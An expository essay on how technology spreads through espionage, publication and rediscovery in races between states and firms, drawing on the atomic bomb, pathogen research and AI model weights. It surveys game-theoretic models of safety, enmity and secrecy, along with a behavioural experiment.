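# Technology proliferation and espionage in competitive development races

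## What spreads in a technology race, and by which routes

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, four years after the first American test. American intelligence analysts had thought mid-1953 the most probable date. They did not yet know how far Soviet agents had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified papers on the test, writes that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Truman (1949) did not mention spies in his public announcement, *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*. He recalled an earlier warning that the essential theory was "already widely known" and that foreign scientists would catch up in time. Both accounts are right, since Soviet physicists could read some of what they needed in journals and agents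 stole some of the rest. The Soviet Union still had to find the uranium and build the factories.

A technology race is a contest in which two or more actors, usually states or companies, try to be first to build a technology, each believing it will be worse off if it comes second. The leader is the actor furthest ahead, and a laggard is any actor behind it. The gap, written Δ in formal models, is the difference in capability between them. It is often easier to measure in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI development, uses the "calendar lag", which is the time since the leader was at the laggard's current level. By the dates in Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the Soviet Union was four years behind the United States on the fission bomb and one year behind on the hydrogen bomb, or three years if the Soviet test of 1953,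 which drew most of its power from fission, does not count.

How hard actors race depends partly on enmity (η), which is how bad an actor thinks a rival's victory would be. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) sets the value of an actor's own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − η, and a disaster at 0. An actor with η near 0 hardly minds who wins, while one with η = 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The same scale applies to companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a firm may well prefer losing to a competitor over a disaster that damages the whole economy.

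Racing matters for safety because of the safety-performance trade-off, in which developers must divide their effort between making a technology safe and making it better or sooner. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state with capability x picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is x − s, and if it wins, it avoids disaster with probability s. The physicist Edward Teller faced this trade-off during the Manhattan Project. He feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations, at a time when nobody in Washington knew how far Germany had got. For AI, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building a system of human-level generality is faster and easier for a developer who ignores safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI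 Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence from a game played under idealised conditions, in which participants who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option.

Proliferation is the spread of a technology to actors whom its developers or their governments did not intend to have it. Atomic research proliferated when it reached the Soviet Union, but not when the United States and Britain pooled it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists racing and proliferation as separate factors that make AI more dangerous. Racing leaves less time for caution. Proliferation gives the technology to people who may misuse it, and it also adds developers, which makes a coordinated pause harder to arrange. Separating the two lets us ask whether racing makes proliferation more likely, and whether proliferation makes a disaster more likely. The answers vary between technologies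 because very different things can spread.

### The things that can spread

The smallest thing that spreads in a technology race is the knowledge that something is possible. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) distinguishes "idea hazards", where a general idea is enough to create a risk, from "data hazards", where the danger comes from specifics such as a blueprint. The feasibility of the atomic bomb was, in Ord's phrase, "just a single bit of information", but it was among the most valuable secrets of the war. Before 1945, a government considering a bomb risked spending a fortune, finding that it was not enough, and having nothing to show for it. Hiroshima showed that a bomb could be built, and the Soviet government expanded its programme at once.

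Designs come next, meaning whatever a person can write down and send: engineering drawings, genetic sequences, source code, laboratory protocols.

Tacit knowledge is the skill that people gain by practice and by working beside experts, and that documents do not carry. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, counts it as a significant part of what bomb designers know. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented, since anyone who wanted them back would have to redo much of the inventing. If that is right, a thief with a complete set of drawings still has a lot to learn. However, the need for such skill is not fixed, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that reducing it is an explicit goal of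 synthetic biology.

Materials and machines can spread as well. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives a list, which he calls incomplete, of what a would-be nuclear state needs: enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, computing power, money, a test site, and institutions able to run a huge construction project. Most of these are neither secret nor easy to take away. Finally, the finished product can spread, whether it is a warhead, a vial of virus or a trained AI model.

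### Bombs, pathogens and AI models

Building an atomic bomb depends mainly on getting fissile material, the uranium-235 or plutonium that sustains the explosion, and a design is useless without it. Ord estimates that separating uranium-235 took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, while all the scientific work, theoretical and practical, took 8%. A rival who stole all the science would still have had to do nearly all the construction, though with a better idea of what to build. Uranium that Soviet troops found in Germany brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year, according to the head of the Soviet bomb programme. That is close to the one or two years that historians usually estimate all the atomic spying saved.

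A pathogen copies itself, so anyone with a small living sample can get more without a factory. It can also escape accidentally, by infecting a laboratory worker who then goes home. Designs matter more for pathogens than for bombs. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, warn that when careful laboratories publish the sequences of viruses they have altered, they make it easier for less regulated laboratories to work on those viruses.

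A thief who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training, has the finished product and can run it with enough computing power. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas copying a file costs almost nothing. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts this with fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure. Computer chips are scarce too, which weakens the contrast, but their scarcity limits how much a thief can do with the model more than whether the thief can get it. A stolen model also becomes outdated, and to train its successor the thief needs the people, the data and far more chips.

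Model weights can spread through theft, but some developers also publish them. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can undo publication, since a hosting site can take the file down but cannot delete the copies already made. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights.

### The routes

Technology reaches unintended recipients through independent rediscovery, publication, sale or assistance, the movement of people, espionage, leaks, and copying from outputs. Ord's account of the early history of the atomic bomb includes examples of nearly all of these.

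The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret. Lev Landau, in the Soviet Union, found it independently a year later. After the news of fission broke in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all had the same idea within about a week of one another. Secrecy cannot prevent this kind of rediscovery, because many people can work out the rest once the missing piece is public.

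Szilard then tried to stop publication. Fermi agreed to hold back, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published two articles in *Nature*. A week after the second appeared, German officials held a secret meeting on fission. Published research can also go unnoticed until espionage reveals its importance. American scientists openly reported the creation of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, but Soviet scientists found the article only three years later, after their spies' reports had made them interested in plutonium.

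Selling or sharing technology can be hard to distinguish from ordinary cooperation between allies. During the Second World War, the United States was supplying the Soviet Union with goods and industrial information when the Soviets officially requested a kilogram of purified uranium. American officials sent some that they had deliberately left impure. A clearer case is that of the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, who confessed in 2004 to selling restricted nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, including designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

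Tacit knowledge spreads mainly through people who change jobs or countries and take their skills with them. Bostrom lists hiring away a rival's employees among the ways firms learn each other's methods. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, expected its scientists to scatter after the war and talk. He therefore commissioned a public account, the Smyth Report, to establish what they could say and what would get them prosecuted. It came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

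The same report leaked information by accident. Its first version contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and stalls the reactor. The editors had meant to leave this out, and they cut it from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two line by line and learned from the cut that the problem was important. Unlike this kind of leak, espionage is deliberate, and it can carry almost anything that fits in a briefcase or a file transfer.

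Copying from outputs requires no access to the developer. An engineer can buy a rival's machine and take it apart. The equivalent in AI is distillation, where one model is trained on another's answers so that it gains some of its abilities.

### How racing might change the spread

Technology is likely to spread more in a race, partly because a project in a hurry hires quickly and gives more people access. About 500,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at some point, partly because bad conditions led many to quit and they had to be replaced. Most were building plants and knew few secrets, so the headcount exaggerates the exposure, but the project still had to vet all of them under a wartime deadline. Hurry also undermines security, as it does safety, because guards, background checks and restrictions on who may read what slow the work.

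A laggard can save time by stealing what the leader had to discover. A lagging company that cannot win by selling its product may give it away to weaken the leader's position. A laggard may also guard its own work less. Ord suggests that the Soviet programme was laxer about security than the American one because it was behind and had less to lose from spies. A physicist looking for its Moscow laboratory got directions from local children, one of whom said it was where "they're making the atomic bomb". Racing also leads to early deployment, which puts the product within reach of people who want to copy it.

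Bostrom conjectures, without offering data, that the rate at which secrets leak may depend on the size of the gap between the two sides, so that a leader cannot keep more than about one generation of weapons to itself. Developing weapons faster would then give the leader no lasting advantage and would push both sides towards more destructive weapons.

The main reason to expect less spread in a race is that secrecy replaces publication. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that AI scientists strongly prefer to share their work openly, but expect that states may want more speed and secrecy as the rewards become clearer. American physics moved from open publication to secrecy after 1939. That secrecy itself revealed information, because in 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals and concluded that the United States must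 be working on a bomb. Rivals also have less reason to sell to or assist each other, although a racer may help its allies more. Racing therefore increases spread overall only if the extra theft, haste and early release outweigh the loss of publications, and the result could easily differ between technologies.

### More holders, more chances

The simplest argument that spread leads to disaster is arithmetic. Suppose that n actors hold a dangerous technology and that each has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given period. A single holder avoids disaster with probability 1 − p, and all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one disaster is therefore

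P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, apply this to laboratories that make influenza viruses more contagious. American records for 2004 to 2010 showed four undetected or unreported infections of laboratory workers in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, one laboratory working for ten years would have about a 2% chance of an escape, and ten laboratories working for ten years (n = 100 laboratory-years) would have an 18% chance. Lipsitch and Galvani reach nearly the same figure. Both papers argue against such experiments, but the infection rate comes from official records. Klotz and Sylvester think the rate is too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include types of laboratory where none of the infections occurred. The chance of a pandemic is lower than the chance of an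 escape, since an infected worker may not spread the virus widely. Lipsitch and Galvani cite an estimate of at least 10% for the chance that one infected worker sets off extensive spread.

The formula assumes that every holder carries the same risk and that the holders are independent. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a race. New holders may be less careful than the first, so p may rise with n. If all holders run copies of one AI model with the same hidden flaw, they may fail together. At least one failure is then less likely than the formula gives, but simultaneous failure everywhere is much more likely. Competing holders also react to one another. If competition led the same ten laboratories to take fewer precautions, and each one's yearly risk doubled to 0.4%, the chance of an escape over the decade would rise from 18% to 33%.

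## Models of a race: how a rival's catching up changes the risk of disaster

The figure of 33% for ten competing laboratories was based on the assumption that competition doubles each one's yearly risk. Game theorists try to work out how competition changes the risk. They specify what each racer wants and knows, then calculate how much safety it would choose. Few of their models include a spy, but nearly all include a gap between leader and laggard, which theft, hiring and copying can all narrow. The key question is whether the racers become more reckless as the gap shrinks.

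### The leader's margin

The usual starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* restates their model, in which each developer has a fixed capability x between 0 and a maximum μ. Each developer gives up some performance for safety s, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The developer with the best performance always wins.

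Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise this, for two states, by adding luck. A state's net performance is still k = x − s, but the better performer only probably wins:

P(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

This is a logistic contest function, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 in performance wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 62% when m is 5 and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the 2016 model returns. Each state's expected payoff adds up the two ways in which the race can end well:

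U_i = s_i · P(i wins) + (1 − η) · s_j · P(j wins)

The limit of perfect decisiveness, with both capabilities known to both sides, is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The laggard can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. So the laggard leaves the leader alone as long as

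(1 − η)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/η

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking the laggard, so it chooses a safety level of min(1, Δ/η), and the risk of disaster is 1 minus that. A larger lead allows more caution. With a gap of 0.6, the leader could go 60% of the way to full safety and still match a rival that took no precautions.

| Gap (Δ) | Disaster risk at η = 0.6 | Disaster risk at η = 0.9 |
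|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 78% |

The main argument that espionage is dangerous is that theft narrows the leader's gap and so lowers the leader's safety. If η is 0.9 and theft cuts the gap, Δ, from 0.6 to 0.2, the leader's safety falls from 0.67 to 0.22, and the risk of disaster rises from 33% to 78%. Treating theft as a fall in Δ is a natural extension of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, who treat capability as fixed and leave spying for later work.

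Oddly, open theft that narrows the gap hurts the thief too. At η = 0.9 the laggard's expected payoff is a tenth of the leader's safety, so it drops from 0.067 to 0.022 when the gap narrows. The laggard would gain from open theft only if it stole enough to take a lead of at least 0.06 in this example. If the theft is secret and the leader still believes the gap is 0.6, the leader keeps its safety at 0.67. The laggard, now only 0.2 behind, can win with a safety of just under 0.47, which gives it seven times its payoff before the theft. The risk of disaster is then about 53%, which is higher than before the theft but lower than if the leader had found out and reduced its own safety.

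Spread can also add racers. With n developers whose capabilities are scattered evenly between 0 and μ, the average risk in the 2016 model is

1 − μ/(η(n + 1)) + (μ − η)^(n+1) / (η(n + 1)μ^n)

when μ is at least η. At η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, this gives 49% for two developers, 61% for three and 73% for five. Nobody has become more hostile or more careless by temperament. With more developers, the best two are simply likely to be closer together.

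### What each side knows

Espionage rarely changes only the gap between rivals (Δ). A spy who steals a method usually also learns how far the rival has got, which changes the state of information, and if the rival catches the spy, enmity (η) may rise.

The direction of enmity's effect is the easiest to determine. At a gap of 0.3, raising enmity (η) from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the risk from 50% to 67%. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more enmity never increases safety, whatever the states know about each other. It is less clear how much the discovery of a spy adds to enmity. Governments assume that their rivals spy on them, so finding an agent they expected may add little. Finding an unsuspected one in the middle of a secret weapons programme is more likely to increase enmity. If theft halved a gap of 0.6 and its discovery raised η from 0.6 to 0.9, the risk would rise from zero to 67%. The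 narrower gap alone would raise it to 50%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations that differ in what states know about each other's capabilities and their own. With no information, neither state knows even its own capability. With private information, each state knows only its own, and with public information, both states know both. They treat a world where spying makes secrets impossible to keep as a case of public information.

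Public information lowers safety in close races and raises it in lopsided ones. This is easiest to see when decisiveness is perfect. With private information, a state can only guess its rival's capability, so it bases its safety on its own capability x and chooses x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. If η = 0.9, a state with capability 0.8 chooses a safety of 0.42, but drops to 0.22 if it learns that its rival's capability is 0.6. A state with capability 1.2 chooses 0.63, but can raise its safety to 1 if it learns that its rival's capability is only 0.2.

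Whether public information is safer on average than private information depends on decisiveness, m. At η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, it is safer when m is below about 6 and riskier for a range above that. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. As m falls, luck matters more and two states that know they are level gain less by cutting corners, so they quickly become more careful. States with private information respond more slowly, because a weak state that is unsure whether it is behind keeps taking risks when it might have given up had it known. Having no information is always at least as safe as having private information. In the limit of perfect decisiveness, the average risk at these settings is 20% with no information and about 49% with private information.

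If this is right, a spy who reports only how far a rival has got may help early in a research programme, when nobody knows which effort will pay off, but do harm near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the atomic bomb race moved from low to high decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the American programme could forecast fairly well how long the remaining work would take.

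Their other historical cases also fit the pattern. Sputnik showed in October 1957 that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and Eisenhower promptly gave new priority to an American satellite project that had been drifting. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons and did not set off a race with its neighbours, whereas American overestimates of Soviet missile numbers led to a large build-up.

These cases are weak tests, because the modellers picked them knowing how they ended, and nobody has measured m for any of them.

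Up to this point only the winner can cause a disaster. Laggards run tests as well, and a stolen design may let them start sooner. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the winner supply a share γ of overall safety and the loser the rest. With no information, each state's safety then shrinks, wherever it was below the maximum of 1, by the factor

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)

With equal shares and η = 0.9, the factor is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. A state that would have chosen a safety of 0.8 now chooses 0.44, and the risk rises from 20% to 56%. The state is less cautious because half the benefit of its caution now comes when its rival wins, an outcome it hardly values. Numerical results for private and public information also show a higher risk.

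The risk of disaster also depends on who catches up. In the same model, a state that is less concerned about a disaster takes more risks, and a careful rival responds by lowering its own safety standards. If the technology spreads to a reckless actor, the original holder can therefore become more reckless too.

### The frustrated laggard

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach the opposite conclusion about some close races. Their paper is a preliminary draft, but unlike the one-shot models, it follows the race over time. Two players each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period each has some chance of moving up. A player can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

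Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The laggard can deploy only one version of the technology, which it barely understands. In one of the paper's illustrations, deploying it has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If the laggard reaches level 2, it can deploy something equally powerful with a 1% chance of disaster. It also has less reason to hurry, since it may now reach the safe level first. So a laggard that would take the greater risk while behind may act more safely once it catches up.

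This happens only if the laggard is both hostile and capable. Write q for the chance that an attempt with level-1 technology ends the race, in victory or disaster, and d for the chance of disaster when a player deploys one level below its knowledge. Under certain conditions on the other parameters, Stafford and colleagues prove the following:

- If η·q is at most 2d, neither player takes any risk, whether they are level or not.
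- If η·q lies between 2d and a higher threshold, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so a tie is riskier than a gap.
- If η·q is above that threshold, the laggard gambles, and a gap is riskier than a tie.

The effect of theft depends on how much is stolen. A laggard with no hope of winning often gives up, and risk is then at its lowest. Stealing enough to have a chance raises the risk, but stealing enough to draw level with the leader may lower it again. The worst theft would be one that gave the laggard a more powerful product without the understanding needed to run it safely. Stafford and colleagues consider a world without secrets but do not conclude whether it would be safer. Openness would make hostile rivals equal, which may restrain them, but it would also turn incapable laggards into capable ones. They suspect it would raise risk further by adding competitors, because each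 would have less hope of being first to a safe version.

The model implies that outsiders might reduce risk by helping a frustrated laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard quits. Stafford and colleagues warn against acting on this too readily. Like Emery-Xu and colleagues, they would rather see the rivals' enmity reduced, because in both models more enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged.

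Their other surprising result is that making a technology safer can make disaster more likely. Each use becomes less risky, but players may start using a version they had been avoiding. This is risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster after fitting better brakes. In an example with η = 0.3, the players don't use their most powerful version while its chance of disaster is above about 20%, and they always use it below about 17%. If safety research cuts that chance from 22% to 15%, the probability that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 16%.

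Once nobody is holding back, further safety improvements do reduce the risk. They also reduce it from the outset when enmity is high enough that the players would use the dangerous version anyway. Risk compensation is therefore mostly a problem between moderate rivals. It is a reason to be cautious about spreading half-finished safety methods. Models of publication and sharing cover this question directly.

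### Firms that can stop

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, ask when competitors would voluntarily stop developing a technology. They model two firms that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. The danger depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and it ends once both firms have stopped. The firms can keep selling what they have already built.

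A laggard adds no danger directly in this model, but it changes the leader's incentives. A firm keeps going while the proportional growth in its profits exceeds the hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time. In one example, the firms divide a market according to their relative technology. A firm whose rival never got started would stop when the hazard reached about 0.43, while two level firms may continue until it reaches 0.80. This supports the original worry about catching up, but through a different mechanism from the leader's shrinking margin.

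If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than that higher point, because a firm that stops can count on the other to follow. If firms take long enough to notice a stop, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But even slow detection can rule this equilibrium out. In another example, where disaster would come after one unit of time on average, it exists only if firms take more than fifteen units on average to notice that a rival has stopped.

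Distrust makes disaster much more likely. Suppose each firm fears that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race forever, and with high trust, rational firms almost always stop. Better monitoring does not always help in the middle range, because it also makes firms more willing to wait until they see that their rival has stopped before stopping themselves. In the example, if firms put the chance that their rival is rational at only 8%, shortening the average monitoring delay to less than about 2.3 units eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units.

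In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than development at full speed, and disaster can occur only when the leading firm's development is ahead of safety research. The firms can race or keep their development level with safety research. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is intermediate, both are equilibria, and when it is high, racing is no longer one.

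In the intermediate cases, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one such case, a leader that slows down while its rival races regardless loses about 1.5% of its expected profit, which is enough to make it race as well. If both firms expect pacing, a leader that is level with safety research waits while the laggard develops at full speed, and they continue together once the laggard has caught up. Here catching up is a step towards restraint. The leader will not wait if safety research is too far behind, because it would give up profit and still be exposed to the danger.

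Hidden progress makes pacing harder to maintain. If a firm's models stay secret until release, it can race unseen and build a lead before anyone responds. When the danger is intermediate, pacing then lasts only if the delay between development and release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using outside evaluators who work inside the companies, such as the testing organisation METR. An evaluator can report how advanced a model is without revealing how to build it. A spy could supply the same information but would probably take the methods as well.

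### People in an artificial race

All these results assume players who calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment with ordinary people. The researchers recruited 471 participants online, and the main analysis covers 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing one competitor. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more immediately. A player who chose it against a Safe opponent got 2.4 units, while the opponent got 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, each got 2 units, and if both chose Safe, each got 1.

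The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

If the game lasted the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would finish with 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average 61 units in the 10% group, so they would be better off ignoring the danger, but they would average only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Yet participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but participants did not.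 A separate test of risk appetite did not predict who would choose Unsafe either.

The finding in the title came from exploratory analysis after those predictions had failed. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but clearly so only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round (p = 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another). After choosing Unsafe themselves, players were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. The opponent's last move was a better predictor than whether a player was ahead or behind. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so, but this fell to about 1.3 times (p = 0.057) in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall than others.

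The results slightly favour the model by Stafford and colleagues, in which laggards take risks because they are behind. Players' replies to an opponent's last move are more like the behaviour of firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models, which watch and respond to each other. But the experiment cannot show whether catching up makes a race safer. The researchers did not assign leads, so players' positions depended partly on their own earlier choices. Players also could not cause a disaster for each other, so the experiment left out the main reason the models give for preferring a rival's safe victory to a reckless victory of one's own.

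### Moves that the models leave out

Real competitors can do more than choose a level of safety. A government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may sabotage the rival's laboratories, go to war or offer a treaty. Companies can lobby, sue or ask their government to intervene. A sceptic can say that leaving out even one of these moves may reverse a model's result, in which case we can learn nothing reliable about espionage from the models.

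War is the most serious example. A big lead makes the race safer in the model with perfect decisiveness, but in reality it might provoke an attack, and theft that narrowed the lead would then remove a reason for war. Suppose that the gap before the theft brings some chance of a war as bad as the disaster, and the gap after it brings none. In the earlier example, where η = 0.9 and the theft cuts the gap from 0.6 to 0.2, the theft would reduce the total risk only if the chance of war were above two-thirds. If the theft cut the gap only to 0.5, a chance above one-sixth would be enough.

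So the sceptic is right that an omitted move can change the answer, though it has to be a large effect to reverse a large one. Taken as a general rule, the objection would also rule out almost any forecast, since every forecast leaves something out. The better response is to add the missing move and see what happens. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* does this for a kind of treaty, in which firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. A firm then loses less when a rival wins, so the pledge works like a reduction in enmity. If the winner gives away a share τ, and firms consider a donation to be a fraction w as bad as a disaster, effective enmity becomes

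η · (1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

With η = 0.9, τ = 0.5 and w = 0.2, it falls to 0.5. The same theft still raises the risk of disaster, but from zero to 60%, compared with 33% to 78% without the pledge. The treaty therefore makes the race safer both before and after the theft.

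## Models of secrecy, sharing and release

A promise to give away profits changes what a racer gains by winning. Racers can also publish a discovery, share it with a rival, release a finished product or keep quiet. Any of these choices can create an information hazard, which Bostrom defines as a risk of harm from the spread, or possible spread, of true information. Blueprints and general ideas are the familiar cases. Others are attention hazards, where someone points out which of many published facts is dangerous, and signalling hazards, where an act reveals something about whoever does it. Secrecy can also be a signal, as when American physicists stopped publishing.

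Bostrom only catalogues these harms and does not weigh them against the benefits of openness. The models below try to do the weighing.

### One optimist is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a bias in any group whose members can each act alone. In its hypothetical example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of them think it too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The formula for laboratory accidents applies here too, with p now the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful release to be beneficial. If p is 10%, the chance that at least one person releases the information is 41% in a group of five and 88% in a group of twenty.

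Everyone in the group is careful and wants the common good, and their estimates are right on average. But the most optimistic estimate decides what happens, and the larger the group, the further that estimate is likely to be above the true value. Auction winners tend to overpay for the same reason.

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that fission could produce an enormously powerful explosion, and decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he came to believe that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues his idea, which Bostrom and colleagues say triggered the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. His case suggests that racing makes the unilateralist's curse worse, because fear of a rival can push everyone's judgement in the same direction. If that fear raised each person's chance of speaking out from 10%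 to 20%, the chance that at least one of five people would do so would rise from 41% to 67%.

The proposed remedy, the principle of conformity, is that people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They could pool their evidence first, although sharing evidence about a dangerous discovery may itself leak it. They could also require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one example, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a sole decision-maker should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but each of four people who could act should wait for an estimate above 1. Finally, they could let the group decide. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA research until a conference at Asilomar could agree on guidelines.

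*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, stresses that the unilateralist's curse applies in full only to people who act naively on their own impressions. A more careful scientist would realise that her choice matters only if everyone else stays silent, and that their silence is evidence against publishing. This reasoning only partly solves the problem. If 15 scientists each have impressions that are right 75% of the time and act on them naively, at least one will publish a harmful paper 99% of the time. By the post's formula, careful scientists would publish it 43% of the time, and would also suppress a beneficial paper 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

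A vote among colleagues with access would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, since most of them presumably opposed a leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, and that a wider group of voters might have supported Ellsberg. They accept that the principle would do harm where people already defer too much. A vote among those able to act also leaves out anyone who thought the technology too dangerous to develop, so in a race the voters would mostly be optimists.

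Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions already control the curse in many fields. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the danger. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare catastrophes, badly regulated fields and new technologies. It can also work in reverse. If a treaty to pause development needs every racer's signature, the racer with the lowest opinion of it can block it.

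### Buying restraint with knowledge

In the unilateralist's curse, all the actors share the same goal. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) instead consider two self-interested rivals and ask when a leader would choose to give knowledge to a laggard. In each period, each state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery or cause an accident that hurts both, or do both. Ordinary discoveries bring steady benefits. Any new discovery might also be the decisive one, which rewards the first state to reach it and causes the other a lasting loss.

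Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays constant. The leader keeps the decisive discovery for itself. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The leader is certain to win and avoids the accidents that the laggard would have caused, while the laggard gets tested technology without having to develop it.

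The deal is stable because the laggard remains close enough to resume the race. Cash payments often fail because the leader pulls further ahead with each discovery, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will race while it still has a chance. Paying everything at the start is no better, since the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

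The gap has to be the right size for the deal to work when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would otherwise race however far behind it was. In one worked example, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, it prefers its chances in a race, and at three or more, the leader is too confident to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. When ordinary discoveries are worth less, a large enough gap always prevents a race, with or without a deal. When they are worth too much, neither a large gap nor a deal prevents one.

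In this example, a theft that cut the gap from three discoveries to two would therefore make the deal possible, while one that cut it from two to one would rule it out. The example also conflicts with the race models on enmity. In those models, making a rival's victory less harmful never adds to the danger. Here, reducing the harm each side suffers from losing from 4 to 1 per period makes the laggard willing to accept the deal at any gap, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to offer it.

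Cheating makes the deal harder to keep but doesn't always prevent it. A laggard might research in secret while still accepting the leader's discoveries. This isn't worthwhile if the decisive discovery is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or harmful enough. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two sides can agree on a transfer every few periods instead. But a leader that has had a run of bad luck may then have nothing new to hand over, and the laggard can't distinguish this from cheating.

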